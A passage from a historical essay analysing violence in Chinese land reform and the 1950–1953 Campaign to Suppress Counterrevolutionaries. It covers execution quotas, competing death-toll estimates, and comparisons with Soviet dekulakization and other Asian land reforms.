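These numbers help to explain why middle peasants became targets. The poor and the labourers needed 53 per cent of the land for an equal share, 29 percentage points more than they had. Landlords and rich peasants could give up 11 points and still keep an equal share themselves. The associations' land, which the rich also controlled, would provide another 13 points. The remaining 5 points could come only from middle peasants.

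That was a fairly small gap, and the village could have accepted it. Draught animals were a bigger problem. Middle peasants owned about two-thirds of them and landlords and rich peasants only a third, so a poor family that wanted an ox for its new field would often have to get it from a family that exploited nobody.

The first targets were collaborators, because the Japanese had occupied Long Bow until 1945. Organizers brought the former village head, tied up, to the first public meeting in twenty years, but hardly anyone would accuse him. The organizers then spoke to people in small groups, found some who were willing to complain, and tried again. After a larger meeting with peasants from across the district, two officials who had worked for the Japanese were executed at the edge of the village.

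Villagers then turned on the landlords. The richest man in Long Bow, Sheng Ching-ho, had lent money to his neighbours and ruined several of them when they could not repay it. Villagers told Hinton that they had beaten Sheng until he revealed some buried silver dollars. This convinced them he had more, so they beat him again, and militiamen started heating an iron bar in a fire. They collected about 500 dollars that night. After that, villagers were unlikely to believe a landlord who said he had no more silver.

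Crowds beat at least a dozen people to death in Long Bow. The dead included a Catholic landlord, the son of another landlord, and Kuo Fu-wang, whose brother had let two of his tenants starve. Other wealthy villagers fled. The activists also took land from smaller owners, including the local vet, and took a donkey from one man and an ox from another.

When Hinton's work team arrived in March 1948, its members believed that the poor had still not received enough. They suspected that corrupt village leaders and secret landlords in the party were to blame. The county's statistics soon showed that most poor families had already received their share, even in the worst-organized villages, and that there was no large hidden fortune left to divide.

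In April the county's party secretary announced new rules that raised the exploitation threshold for rich peasants from 15 to 25 per cent, as the national government would do in 1950. Officials could class a family as rich only if it had also lived by exploitation in all three years before the Japanese left. The secretary said that calling a middle peasant rich was "as serious as killing him". All eleven villages had to classify every family again, and many former targets became "wrongly struggled" middle peasants who were owed compensation.

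Returning their property was unpopular. Party members complained that they had made accusations when nobody else dared to and were now being asked to give up their rewards. The village argued at length over a single cart. That July villagers raided the home of Yu Pu-ho, a rich widow from the only gentry family they had never touched, and found hidden valuables. The raid showed that some searches did uncover hidden wealth, which made it harder to persuade people to stop. In August the village made a final redistribution to fill the remaining gaps.

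Hinton supported land reform and thought its violence was justified. He had not seen the killings himself and relied mostly on people who had taken part, since many of the victims were dead or had fled. Where their stories conflicted, he chose the version that best fitted the other facts. But he had no reason to invent a dozen fatal beatings by his own side, so his account of the abuses is more reliable than his judgement that they were necessary. He also warned that Long Bow was unusual. It had many Catholics and weak clans, and it had missed wartime rent reduction because of the occupation.

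DeMare disputes the party's view, which Hinton largely shared, that landlords stayed rich for generations and the poor had no way to rise. DeMare points out that families divided their land among all their sons, which made large estates hard to keep together, and that some tenants were better off than people who owned land. Villagers reasonably hoped to buy fields by working hard.

Evidence from Long Bow partly supports both sides. Sheng ruined a rich peasant and a middle peasant as well as poorer borrowers, so families did move between classes. But they moved down because a powerful neighbour had lent to them on harsh terms, which is close to what the party said was happening.

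### Did land bring in soldiers?

In *The Economics of Mobilizing Free-riders* (reissued as a working paper by the University of Hong Kong's Centre for Quantitative History in January 2026), the economist Peiyuan Li tests whether land reform helped the Communist army recruit soldiers. Li uses the death records of 566,161 Communist soldiers, which give each man's home county and date of death, and treats deaths as a measure of how many men a county sent to fight.

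The study covers 627 counties, which began land reform in different months. Li used a method called difference-in-difference to compare how deaths changed after reform in counties where land ownership had been very unequal and in counties where it had been more equal. Li used inequality as a proxy for how much land peasants gained, and measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Li also measured each county's distance from the nearest Nationalist base in each month.

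With all the controls included, the estimated effect of inequality on deaths after reform was:

effect = 0.333 − 4.093 × distance (in thousands of kilometres)

The effect of inequality on deaths after reform is positive near Nationalist bases and falls to zero at about 81 kilometres. On a logarithmic scale, it is 0.169 at 40 kilometres and −0.076 at 100. A county whose Gini coefficient was 0.19 higher, a typical difference from the average, had about 3 per cent more deaths at 40 kilometres and about 1.5 per cent fewer at 100. The pattern is statistically clear, but the effect is small.

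Li's equation implies that deaths rose overall after land reform in distant counties with average inequality, by about 7 per cent at 40 kilometres and 10 per cent at 100. These figures are rough because each combines four estimates, but they give little support to the idea that reform kept men in safer areas at home.

Li's explanation is that peasants near Nationalist bases had the most to fear from the landlords' return. If the army lost there, the Homecoming Legion could arrive within days, and some peasants were so worried about this that they refused land or secretly gave it back. Peasants further away could keep their land and leave the fighting to others. Li's model shows how the choice might work. Suppose that:

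- the two armies are equally strong, so the Communists have a 1 in 2 chance of winning;
- their chance rises to 2 in 3 if the peasants join;
- one recruit in ten dies;
- a peasant's new land is worth 100.

Staying at home is then worth 50. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 2/3 × 100 = 60, minus a third of the harm from the landlords' revenge, which the peasants have a 1 in 3 chance of suffering. They will fight if that harm is less than 30.

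The model does not quite match the explanation. In the model, landlords punish only the peasants who fought, so fear of revenge is a reason to stay at home, and peasants fight to avoid losing land. The model also treats peasants as a single group, but one extra recruit hardly changes the outcome of a war, so each peasant would still do better by letting his neighbours fight. Pressure from the village or the party probably partly explains why peasants enlisted anyway. Li found no strong link between deaths and party membership, which he used to measure coercion, but membership is a crude measure of who was forced to enlist.

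Two further tests give the explanation some support. Landlord bands attacked more often in counties that had been unequal and were close to Nationalist bases. The pattern in the deaths also disappeared after August 1948, when the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, announced that he would recognize land reform in any territory he recaptured. The second test is weaker than it looks because the Nationalist armies in the north collapsed within months, which would have reduced peasants' fears whatever Chiang had promised.

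Counties near the front may have lost more men because the fighting was there, though Li's comparison partly accounts for this. Li had land records for fewer than half of the area's counties and used regional averages for the rest. The party tended to begin reform far from Nationalist forces, so the timing of reform depended partly on the danger.

Li concludes that the party designed land reform to recruit soldiers. Its leaders' statements at the time are better evidence of this intent than death records, which cannot show it. Li quotes Mao as saying in May 1946 that giving peasants land would make the party more powerful. That makes recruitment a likely motive, but the party had also been confiscating land in the early 1930s, long before this war.

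Seizing land also hurt the Communists militarily. *Property over Loyalty*, a study of senior Nationalist officers, found that those whose home regions went through land reform were about 10 per cent more likely to stay loyal. Most of them came from wealthy families, and the effect was concentrated in regions where wealth had been most unequal.

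## Execution quotas and the number killed in China, 1947–1953

In the second half of 1950 the Communist Party resumed land reform, this time in the newly conquered centre and south of China. The new land law banned indiscriminate killing, but in October the party began the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries, which ran until the end of 1953. Its declared targets were bandits, Nationalist agents, leaders of religious sects and "local tyrants", and officials could treat almost any hated landlord as a local tyrant.

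### How executions helped land reform

For two years party leaders had been trying to stop what they called "chaotic beating and killing" in the villages. *On the Execution Ratio in the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries* (Zuo Ci, 2020) cites a report from three counties in Hebei province, where 151 local officials had beaten 181 people to death in three months. In May 1950 Peng Zhen, the party secretary of Beijing, argued that officials had overcorrected and were now far too lenient. China decided in October to enter the Korean War, and within days the Central Committee adopted Peng's view in a directive to the whole party.

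The party did have armed enemies, and guerrillas were killing party workers in some areas. Luo Ruiqing, the minister of public security, wrote in *The Great Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries* (1951) that the Nationalists had left 80,000 agents and several hundred thousand bandits in the southwest alone. Luo was defending his own campaign, however, and officials used the word "bandit" loosely.

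Armed resistance is a better explanation for the start of the campaign to suppress counterrevolutionaries than for the number of villagers who died in it. *Reconsidering the campaign to suppress counterrevolutionaries* (Tom, 2011) summarizes an article by the historian Yang Kuisong, who studied the campaign in party archives. According to this summary, Mao believed that executing only enemies of the state would not win people over. The party therefore widened the campaign to include people whom villagers hated, such as landlords, and most of the executions took place in the countryside.

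Other leaders connected the two campaigns just as directly. In October 1950, Liu Shaoqi told security officials that they had to kill one landlord in a hundred as a warning to the rest, though he added that "we are not doing arithmetic". In a February 1951 letter, Mao wrote that peasants would not dare to divide the land unless the party killed local tyrants.

Zuo gives an example from the town of Pitong, in Sichuan, where landlords had to return the deposits that tenants had paid on their leases. They were handing back 4 to 5 million yuan a day in the inflated currency of the time. After officials publicly tried and shot two landlords, the daily total rose to 12 or 13 million. Stalin had expected the grain arrests of 1928 to have the same effect.

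### One person per thousand

At first Mao sent telegrams suggesting how many people particular places should execute. In January 1951 he told the leaders of Guangdong that it was "very good" that they had already killed 3,700 people, and that they could aim for 8,000 or 9,000 that year. The telegrams appear in *Mao Zedong and the Third National Security Conference*, an article by Yin (2021), a former senior police official.

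At a Politburo meeting of 14–18 February, the leadership agreed on a general guideline that officials could execute one person per thousand of the population, but should execute half or two-thirds of that number before deciding whether to continue. Zuo found the guideline in an archived copy of the meeting's decisions; the party left it out of the published version. According to the archived text, the proposal came from Deng Xiaoping and Deng Zihui, who led the party in the southwest and the central south respectively.

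Zuo thinks Mao already had roughly one execution per thousand people in mind in January, but the evidence is weak. Mao had suggested 1,000 to 2,000 executions in Shanghai for 1951, which was at most 0.4 per thousand. Zuo gets close to the later guideline only by assuming that the city would execute similar numbers in the following years. In a 1926 article, Mao put big landlords and their families at 320,000 of China's 320 million rural people, which is also one per thousand, but no known document connects that estimate to the execution guideline.

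Whatever its source, the ratio was not based on a count of dangerous people. The Vietnamese Communists adopted the same one per thousand for their land reform in 1953, though Vietnam had a different history and different landlords.

The guideline was easy to turn into a number:

quota = population ÷ 1,000

Hubei province had about 25 million people, so its quota was 25,000. Its party committee drew up a plan on 15 February, while the Politburo was still meeting. The province had already executed about 8,000 people, and the committee planned to execute 7,000 more by the middle of the year and another 10,000, who had not yet been arrested, by the end of land reform in 1952.

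China as a whole had about 550 million people, so the guideline allowed 550,000 executions, with roughly 275,000 to 370,000 in the first round.

Mao himself exceeded the ratio almost immediately. In mid-February he asked Shanghai for at least 3,000 executions that year, or 0.5 per thousand of the 6 million people he thought lived there, but for Nanjing he suggested more than 2,000. He believed Nanjing had 500,000 people, which put the rate at over four per thousand. The city actually had about 960,000, so the rate was still twice the guideline.

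### Bidding for more

The October 1950 directive had required provincial approval for death sentences. In February 1951 Mao let prefectures approve the simpler cases, and in many places the power soon passed to the counties. When the security ministry warned that arrests in Hubei might cause panic among officials, Mao replied, "Hubei is doing very well, don't dump cold water on them."

Regional leaders began asking for higher quotas. Guizhou province wanted to execute three people per thousand, and Liuzhou prefecture in Guangxi wanted five. Mianyang prefecture in Sichuan had executed 2,250 people by 10 March and planned another 1,950 by 15 April, for a total of 4,200 in a population of 2.8 million, or 1.5 per thousand. One of its ten counties, Jintang, planned exactly 1,000.

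Some officials had trouble finding enough people to execute. In Sichuan's Pi county, which had already executed 178 "bandits and tyrants", judicial officials asked where they were supposed to find more. According to Zuo, they feared both missing the target and being blamed for killing the wrong person. Officials in Guizhou kept the papers authorizing executions in case someone later held them to account. One district there reported eight executions, but one of the eight had died fourteen years earlier and three had run away after seeing the notice of their sentences.

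In Hongtong county, Shanxi, officials planned to execute eighteen people on 18 March. To reach that number, they falsely accused five villagers from landlord and rich peasant families of murder. A visiting prosecutor reopened the case in time to save the five. In Tongcheng county, Anhui, officials proposed sixteen executions, and the prefecture refused to approve any of them. The county officials assumed it had agreed and shot all sixteen people, including six landlords, without opening the envelope containing its reply. A later review found that eleven of the sixteen should never have been arrested.

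The archives of western Sichuan contain similar cases. Zhou writes in *Violence in Revolutionary China* that officials in some places killed people so quickly that they later had to invent crimes, and often names, to satisfy party inspectors.

These cases do not show how common wrongful executions were. Hubei's own officials examined 382 executions in a sample of townships and decided that 63 of the victims, about one in six, had not deserved death. The officials judged by the party's rules and had strong reason to keep the number low.

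By early May officials had executed more than 200,000 people in the central south, close to 1.5 per thousand, and about 108,000 in East China, or 0.78 per thousand. The central south had a quarter of China's population but about two-fifths of the roughly 500,000 executions nationwide by then. Deng Zihui, the region's leader, later recalled that it had carried out land reform and the suppression campaign together so that each would help the other. The region also had a long history of civil war between Communists and their opponents, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference land reform explains.

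### Slowing the campaign

On 23 March 1951 Huang Kecheng, the party secretary of Hunan, told Mao that officials were making careless arrests and that he intended to limit the killing. Yin says Huang was the first provincial leader to propose this and that Mao ignored him. In mid-April the regional bureau for the central south ordered four provinces to stop mass executions and took back the power to approve death sentences. Over the next month officials in those provinces executed more than 50,000 people, most of them without approval.

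The expectation of limits on executions probably increased the killing for a time. According to Tufts University's *China*, local officials rushed to kill as many people as they could before they had to stop. In eastern Sichuan, they executed 6,000 people in the six days before a deadline to return power over death sentences to the province.

Mao himself began to restrain the executions on 20 April. He told regional leaders that the east, central south and southwest would all have to exceed one per thousand, but not by too much. The southwest planned another 60,000 executions, and he suggested killing 30,000 people and putting the other 30,000 to work on roads, dams and farmland. Guizhou had asked for 22,000 to 25,000 more executions. Mao allowed a little over 10,000, although this would take the province above two per thousand. He argued that too many killings would lose the party public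 sympathy and waste labour.

In May he called a national security conference and largely rewrote its resolution. It set these rules:

- the normal limit was 0.5 to 1 execution per thousand people, with an absolute maximum of 2;
- only provinces could approve executions, and only prefectures could approve arrests;
- officials had to suspend most arrests and executions for four months;
- many prisoners who qualified for execution would receive a death sentence suspended for two years, with forced labour. Chinese courts still use suspended death sentences today.

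Executions continued after the spring of 1951, but at a slower pace. Officials in Shanghai shot 284 people on 15 June, and the recorded number of executions in East China rose by at least 31,000 between the spring and October, to 139,435. About three-quarters of all the campaign's recorded executions took place before October 1951. Some of the decline may reflect concealment. According to 8964 Museum, Yang found that officials began to hide executions after Mao criticized excessive killing in April.

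Yin seems right to credit Mao with ending the worst of the killing and to blame him for starting it. Local officials often went further than Mao asked, as Soviet officials had in 1930, but he had set the first quotas, pressed reluctant cities to raise theirs and made death sentences easier to approve.

### Estimates of the dead

In January 1954 the deputy security minister, Xu Zirong, reported that officials had executed 712,000 people in the campaign, imprisoned 1.29 million and placed 1.2 million under surveillance. Tom and China Unofficial Archives both put the executions at about 1.24 per thousand of a population of 500 million, but 712,000 would be 1.42 per thousand of that population. The lower rate fits a population of about 574 million, close to China's actual total in 1952. Both rates exceed the guideline, and in Fujian province the rate reached about 2.5 per thousand.

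Estimates for land reform vary more. Macmillan's textbook *Socialism in the Countryside* gives the common range of 1 to 2 million landlords. *Chinese Land Reform (土地改革) Overview*, from Chinese History for Teachers, quotes the historian Frank Dikötter, who thinks the number of victims was unlikely to be below 1.5 to 2 million. *Morality, Coercion and State Building by Campaign in the Early PRC* (Strauss, 2006) reports estimates from 1 million to more than 5 million for the two campaigns together.

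| Source | Period | Deaths | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao's telegram to Liu, March 1948 (in Zuo) | Land reform to early 1948 | About 100,000 | Victims of "chaotic beating and killing" |
| Party count (in Batson) | 1947 | 250,000 | Landlords and rich peasants in North China |
| Liu to the Soviet ambassador, 1950 (in Zuo) | 1947–1948 | At least 250,000 | Deaths in land reform |
| Xu's report (in Yin) | 1950–1953 | 712,000 | Executions of "counterrevolutionaries" |
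| Macmillan | To 1952 | 1–2 million | Landlords killed in land reform |
| Dikötter (in Chinese History for Teachers) | 1947–1952 | 1.5–2 million or more | People killed in land reform |
| Strauss | Early 1950s | 1–5 million | Both campaigns, including deaths at public meetings |

The two figures of 250,000 may well come from the same party count, so their agreement is weak evidence for the number. Each is two and a half times Mao's estimate of early 1948.

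The party's own figures total about 962,000 deaths, with 250,000 in 1947 and 712,000 in 1950–1953. Not all of the 712,000 were landlords. Even if they had been, Dikötter's lower figure of 1.5 million would require another 538,000 deaths missing from these records, or about 270 in each of China's roughly 2,000 counties.

Some counties had killing on that scale. Zhou reports that villagers in Zizhong county, Sichuan, beat more than 400 people to death within ten days, and that seventy people in Zhanyi county, Yunnan, died under torture within twenty days. But these cases were bad enough to alarm higher authorities, and many other counties were probably less violent. The 1.5 million figure is therefore possible but depends heavily on deaths that nobody counted. For the period up to early 1948, Dikötter himself calls the statistical evidence "woefully inadequate", in a passage quoted by The New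 York Review of Books. A total of about one million for both campaigns is better supported and probably a minimum.

### Double counting and missing deaths

Adding an estimate of deaths in land reform to one for the suppression campaign can count the same person twice. Tufts University reaches 3.5 million by adding at least 1.5 million deaths in land reform to 2 million in the suppression campaign, but notes that officials sometimes lumped the two groups together. For example, both estimates might include a landlord whom a village court had shot as a local tyrant.

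Officials at the time also mixed land reform with the suppression campaign. Yin explains that Shandong's leaders limited executions to below one per thousand in the spring of 1951 because killings in the two campaigns together had already exceeded that ratio. Strauss found that Shanghai county held mass meetings against 779 people in 1951 as part of land reform. Only about a quarter of them were landlords, while almost a third were classed as counterrevolutionaries.

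Both sets of records omit other deaths. Villagers beat many people at struggle sessions, public meetings where they accused and humiliated a chosen target. If a landlord died of his injuries, officials often did not record an execution, because the death suggested they had lost control of the meeting. In Zizhong the authorities responded to the beatings by telling villagers not to kill anyone in broad daylight, which would have made later deaths even harder to count. The execution figures also exclude suicides, and the 712,000 excludes deaths in prison.

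### Public executions and deported families

The Soviet quotas of 1930 were mainly for deporting whole families, while the Chinese quotas were for executing individuals. In China, an executed landlord's widow and children usually stayed in the village and received some land. The Soviet deportees who died mostly did so in distant settlements, where few other peasants could see them. Chinese officials wanted an audience, and more than 10,000 people attended one sentencing rally in Shanghai. Tufts University reports that nearly 3 million listened on the radio.

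The Chinese campaign was closer to Stalin's Order 00447 of 1937 in its use of execution quotas and in the leadership's readiness to raise them. The Soviet police, however, carried out their executions in secret. The 386,798 death sentences under the order came to about 2.4 per thousand Soviet citizens, roughly twice the recorded Chinese rate.

### Inherited class labels

Landlords and rich peasants made up 4.3 per cent of the population, according to *The Common Program of The People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, or more than 20 million people. Most survived, but they kept their class labels after losing their property. Under the cabinet's rules of August 1950, a landlord who worked and obeyed the law for five years could apply for a new status, and children under eighteen were not normally to be classed as landlords. But officials recorded a child's family origin, usually the father's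 label, and used it in decisions about schooling, jobs, military service and party membership.

The labels became dangerous again during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966. Walder estimates that it killed between 1.1 and 1.6 million people, most of them through repression by the authorities, but he does not count landlord families separately. In Dao county, Hunan, local officials and militiamen killed more than 4,000 people in 1967. Most of the victims came from families labelled landlord or rich peasant, and some had been born after land reform.

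In *Collective Violence in Political Movements* (2016), Yan Fei uses 2,213 published county histories to argue that the system of political identities helped such violence spread, because people could earn rewards or protect themselves by attacking someone with a worse status. Officials from richer families had felt similar pressure in 1947.

In January 1979 the party removed the labels from most of the landlords and rich peasants who still had them, and ordered officials to treat their children like other villagers.

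Many of the families later recovered. In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina and colleagues (2020) compared people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite with people from other families. The revolution had largely removed the elite's advantage among their children, but the grandchildren earned about 16 per cent more than their peers and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. The researchers attribute this partly to skills and values passed down within families and partly to surviving ties among relatives. The comparison leaves out families that the killings wiped out, and it cannot show how much better the survivors' descendants would have done without decades of discrimination.

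## Why the owners were removed and not taxed

The Soviet government was still taxing kulaks in 1929, and the Chinese Communist Party was still taxing landlords in 1945. Both taxes worked imperfectly, but they brought in grain every year and left the owners where they were. Of the several explanations scholars have offered for why the two governments gave up this income, most account better for the seizure of the farms than for what happened to their owners afterwards.

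### When seizure is worth more than a tax

Perhaps the state wanted more than a tax could bring in. The Soviet government needed grain for its growing towns and for export, and the Chinese party needed supplies for an army. A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a government would gain more by seizing property than by taxing it.

Suppose that owners produce Y a year and the state takes a share t in tax. The state discounts future income at a rate r, so at r = 0.1 it values 110 next year the same as 100 today. Each year there is also a risk h that the owners defeat the state, after which it collects nothing. Taxing them is then worth:

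tY ÷ (r + h)

If the state seizes the farms, it gets their accumulated wealth K at once, and then a share s of the output Y′ of whoever works the land next. It also pays a one-off cost C for police, guards and troops. Seizure is worth:

K + sY′ ÷ r − C

Let t = 0.2, Y = 100, r = 0.1, K = 50, s = 0.3, Y′ = 60 and C = 40.

| | Taxing | Seizing |
|---|---|---|
| No danger from owners (h = 0) | 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 | 50 + 180 − 40 = 190 |
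| 10 per cent danger each year (h = 0.1) | 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 | 50 + 180 − 40 = 190 |

With no danger, taxing is slightly better. With a 10 per cent danger, seizing is worth almost twice as much as taxing, even though output has fallen by 40 per cent. Taxing would be the better choice again only if output fell by more than 70 per cent. The choice depends on the danger that the rulers believe in, and Soviet leaders had talked of war and kulak sabotage since 1927.

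Haste also favours seizing over taxing. If the state discounts the future at 20 per cent and the owners pose no danger, taxing and seizing are both worth 100. At any higher rate, seizing is worth more because the state gets the accumulated wealth immediately. A high rate fits a leadership trying to industrialize within a few years.

The calculation also depends on the state being able to take 30 per cent of the harvest after seizure but only 20 per cent before it. If it could tax the original owners at 30 per cent without reducing their output, taxing would be worth 300 and there would be no financial case for seizure. The Soviet government had tried to extract more from kulaks, who responded by sowing less and selling their animals. Officials could collect more easily from a collective farm because they could watch one threshing floor instead of a hundred barns.

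The wish for resources explains seizure in China rather well. Landlords did no farm work, so their tenants could keep producing as before. With Y′ = 100 and a state share of only 20 per cent, seizing is worth 210, more than taxing, even when the landlords are harmless. But villagers kept most of what they took from landlords. Without the seized wealth, the figure drops to 160, and the party would have needed some other benefit, such as recruits.

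This explanation is weaker in the Soviet case. Kulaks worked their own land, and many had little left to seize by the time the brigades arrived. If K is 10 instead of 50, seizing is worth 150, and only fear or haste can explain the choice to seize.

### A farmer with no farm

The calculation assumes that seizure ends the danger, but dispossessed families have more reason to fight, even if they have fewer means. If they stay in the village and are as dangerous as before, the state's later income is at risk too. Seizing is then worth 50 + 18 ÷ 0.2 − 40 = 100, the same as taxing, and the state would pay up to 90 more to remove them.

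In December 1929, Bauman's subcommittee proposed taking the kulaks' property but keeping most of them in the collective farms. The Politburo chose exile instead, so it must have wanted something confiscation alone would not provide.

Fear of revenge is the best explanation for many of the Chinese killings of 1947, when landlords' bands were returning home behind the Nationalist army. It explains the executions of 1951 less well, because the Nationalists had left the mainland by then, although the Korean War led some people to expect their return. A government worried about revenge would also have set quotas according to local danger, but the Politburo in Beijing began with a uniform quota of one execution per thousand people. In the Soviet Union, Yagoda expected an insurrection, but the decree of January 1930 left most kulaks in their own districts, which would have been reckless if the leadership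 had thought them all dangerous.

A government that wants to intimidate other people needs them to see the punishment, so Chinese officials shot landlords in front of crowds. The Soviet evidence is disputed. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) argues that Stalin would have used the press if he had wanted to deter people, and that he kept his campaigns secret because he feared making more enemies. This is convincing for 1937, when the police made arrests at night and told families of the executed that their relatives were in prison. It is less convincing for 1930, when the decree was secret but peasants could see the brigades at their neighbours' houses.

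The need for forced labour explains where the Soviet government sent kulaks better than it explains why the government removed them. If the aim had been to recruit loggers, the government would have chosen healthy adults instead of whole families.

The Chinese party also removed landlords because it wanted villagers to commit themselves. Javed argues that taking part in public violence made villagers readier to obey the new state afterwards. Outsiders and a few local activists carried out much of dekulakization, so villagers' complicity probably mattered less in the Soviet case.

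### Destroying a rival elite

In Chinese villages the landlord was often also the lender, the clan leader and the man who dealt with the county government. Taking his land weakened him in all these roles. Albertus (2015), in *A Theory of Land Reform*, uses this political effect to explain land redistribution in general. He argues that large-scale redistribution needs a ruler with few institutional constraints, since a legislature can withhold the money and a disorganized bureaucracy can fail to carry it out. It also needs a split between the people who govern and the people who own the land. Given that split, redistribution destroys a potential rival to the ruler, shows his supporters that he depends on them and not on landowners, and wins the support of poor peasants who might otherwise rebel.

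Albertus's earlier *Political regimes and redistribution*, which uses data mainly from Latin America, found that autocracies redistributed the most. This contradicts the common expectation that democracies redistribute the most because poor voters demand it. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) likewise concludes that land reform is easier under dictatorships without checks and balances, especially when the elite is divided.

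China fits Albertus's theory closely. The party's leaders owed nothing to landlords, many of whom supported the Nationalists, and they needed the support of the poor. The theory also explains why the party was gentler during the war with Japan, when it wanted landlords on its side. But Li points out that the state took all the land back within a decade, which is hard to explain if the main purpose of giving it out had been to win over the poor.

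The Soviet case fits much less well, because the landed elite had disappeared in 1917. Kulaks had no army, no party and no seats in the government. But they had influence over their neighbours, which mattered to the Bolsheviks, who were weak in the villages and had lost the only free national election they ever faced, in November 1917. The Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, won 21 million of 35 million votes, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter. Collectivization also took land from the poor and middle peasants, whom the ruler in Albertus's theory would be trying to win over. The Soviet government was breaking up a village society that might resist it, and the kulaks were the easiest part of that society to attack first.

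Very unequal landholdings don't explain the violence in China either. Li puts landlords there at about 5 per cent, holding 30 per cent of the land and averaging 5.77 acres per family. In Mexico and Bolivia, 3 per cent held over 90 per cent of the land, in holdings that averaged 1,895 acres, yet neither country used execution quotas in its land reform. Even if Albertus is right about when rulers attack landowners, the violence still needs explaining, because rulers can destroy a landlord's power by buying his land cheaply.

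### Land reforms in five neighbouring states

Several Asian governments broke up landlords' estates in the same decade as China. All of them either feared communism or were committed to it, so they had strong political reasons to act.

| Reform | Payment | Who carried it out | What happened to landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–1950 | Cash and bonds, which inflation made nearly worthless | Japanese government under American occupation | Stayed, often with a small holding |
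| Taiwan, 1949–1953 | Bonds and company shares | Nationalists who had fled the mainland | Stayed, and some went into business |
| South Korea, from 1950 | Bonds, which lost most of their value in the war | Elected anti-communist government | Lost their estates but were not a target for liquidation |
| North Korea, 1946 | None | Communists backed by the Soviet army | Moved to other districts or fled south |
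| North Vietnam, 1953–1956 | Little or none | Communists advised by China | Faced public trials, prison and in some cases execution |

The payments were low. Taiwan's government paid 2.5 times the annual yield of the main crop, so a landlord collecting the legal maximum rent of 37.5 per cent of that yield got less than seven years' rent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the right to collect rent permanently is worth ten years' rent, so he lost about a third of the value of his land. South Korea paid 1.5 times the yield, or three years' rent for a landlord who had been taking half the crop. These reforms were partly expropriation, but the landlords kept something to live on and had less reason to take revenge.

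In Japan and Taiwan the rulers had few ties to the landowners, as Albertus would expect. The Americans were occupying Japan after defeating it, and the Nationalists had come to Taiwan from the mainland. Nationalists who had protected landlords in China were willing to break up estates in Taiwan, where the land belonged to other people. Taiwanese landlords had also seen Nationalist troops kill thousands of islanders in 1947, so the offer of bonds for their land carried a threat of force. But these governments had no reason to make villagers attack the landlords. They were trying to keep the villages quiet, because a communist party was offering peasants the same land through revolution.

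North Korea is a better test of ideology. Its communists began taking land without compensation in March 1946 and finished in less than a month. They forced larger landlords out of their home districts but offered a plot elsewhere to those willing to farm. Many crossed into the American zone instead. Because the government could get rid of landlords by letting them leave, it had much less need to kill them. Their flight did not entirely remove the danger of revenge, since some of the refugees later joined violent anti-communist groups in the South.

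An open border did not prevent killing in North Vietnam. From 1949 the communists made only modest rent cuts, because landlords were supporting their war against France. Once Chinese aid arrived in 1950, the party could manage without the landlords, and in 1953 it began mass campaigns on the Chinese model. Nearly a million people moved to South Vietnam after the country was divided in 1954, but the land reform became more violent in its later stages. Estimates of executions range from 800 to 200,000, and scholars using party and foreign archives have tended to put the number around 13,500.

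The first landlord executed, Nguyen Thi Nam, had helped the communists fight the French. Her death showed other landlords that past services would not protect them, but the party is very unlikely to have chosen her because she was dangerous. A Vietnamese economics institute later concluded that officials had wrongly classified almost 72 per cent of the 172,008 people they had labelled landlords or rich peasants. In 1956 the party admitted serious errors and began to release prisoners and reclassify families.

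These countries differed in many other ways, including whether they were at war, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. It does show that governments, including a communist one, could destroy landlords' economic power without killing many of them. The killing was worst where there was a wartime threat and the party used a method that depended on villagers denouncing their neighbours. China exported that method and the ratio of one execution per thousand people to North Vietnam through training courses and advisers.

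### Leaders' strategy and Marxist ideology

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino would explain the difference mainly through the leaders. In *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of political or military leaders, who use it to achieve their most important goals or remove their most serious threats. It does not require widespread hatred, and most people take no active part.

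Leaders started the violence, but they could not always control people who had property to gain or who feared a landlord's return. Stalin and Mao both changed policy by telegram, and executions in China slowed after Mao called for restraint. At Long Bow, ordinary villagers would not accuse a hated official until organizers had persuaded them in small groups. But Chinese villagers also beat many landlords to death themselves, sometimes while the leadership was trying to stop it.

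Valentino's *Final Solutions*, the book based on this thesis, sets the threshold for mass killing at 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. The Chinese executions of 1950–1953 far exceeded it. The recorded death sentences in dekulakization fell short, so dekulakization reaches the threshold only if deaths in exile count as intentional. Counting at least some of them seems reasonable, given the evidence of knowing neglect.

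*Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book in The Wilson Quarterly, found the book convincing on Soviet and Chinese collectivization but weaker on other cases. The reviewer mainly objected that leaders can pursue an irrational goal by rational means, and that Valentino does not adequately explain where the goal comes from. The objection applies to the kulaks as well. Fear of a revolt can explain why Stalin wanted to break peasant resistance, but not the ideas he took from Marxism, that private farming had to end and that a man with two cows and a hired hand was a capitalist.

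The sociologist Michael Mann (2005) gives ideology a larger role. In *The Dark Side of Democracy*, he uses "classicide" to mean the intended mass killing of an entire social class. He thinks only left-wing regimes are tempted by it, because only they believe they can do without the class they oppose. Landlords and factory owners know they need workers. When the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in 1965–1966, most of the victims were poor peasants, but the killers were targeting communists and did not want to eliminate the peasantry.

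Mann's point explains why both parties were harshest to owners when they thought production could continue without them. Stalin attacked the kulaks only once he believed that collective farms could replace their grain, and China's 1950 law spared the rich peasants, who worked their own fields.

However, believing that a class is unnecessary does not require killing its members. The Soviet party had tolerated kulaks for most of the 1920s, and the Chinese party called off its attack in 1948. Ideology explains who the targets were and why it was hard to compensate people whom the party regarded as thieves, but it explains much less about when the party attacked.

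"Classicide" is also too strong a word for most of what happened. The Soviet government deported far more kulaks than it shot, and most Chinese landlords survived. Li cites estimates that about a tenth of landlords put on trial were executed. Mann himself says that Stalinists and Maoists committed classicide only in "short bursts" and that it overlapped with policy mistakes and callousness. In *Communist Cleansing* (2004), he does not call these campaigns genocide, because the regimes almost never intended to destroy whole peoples.

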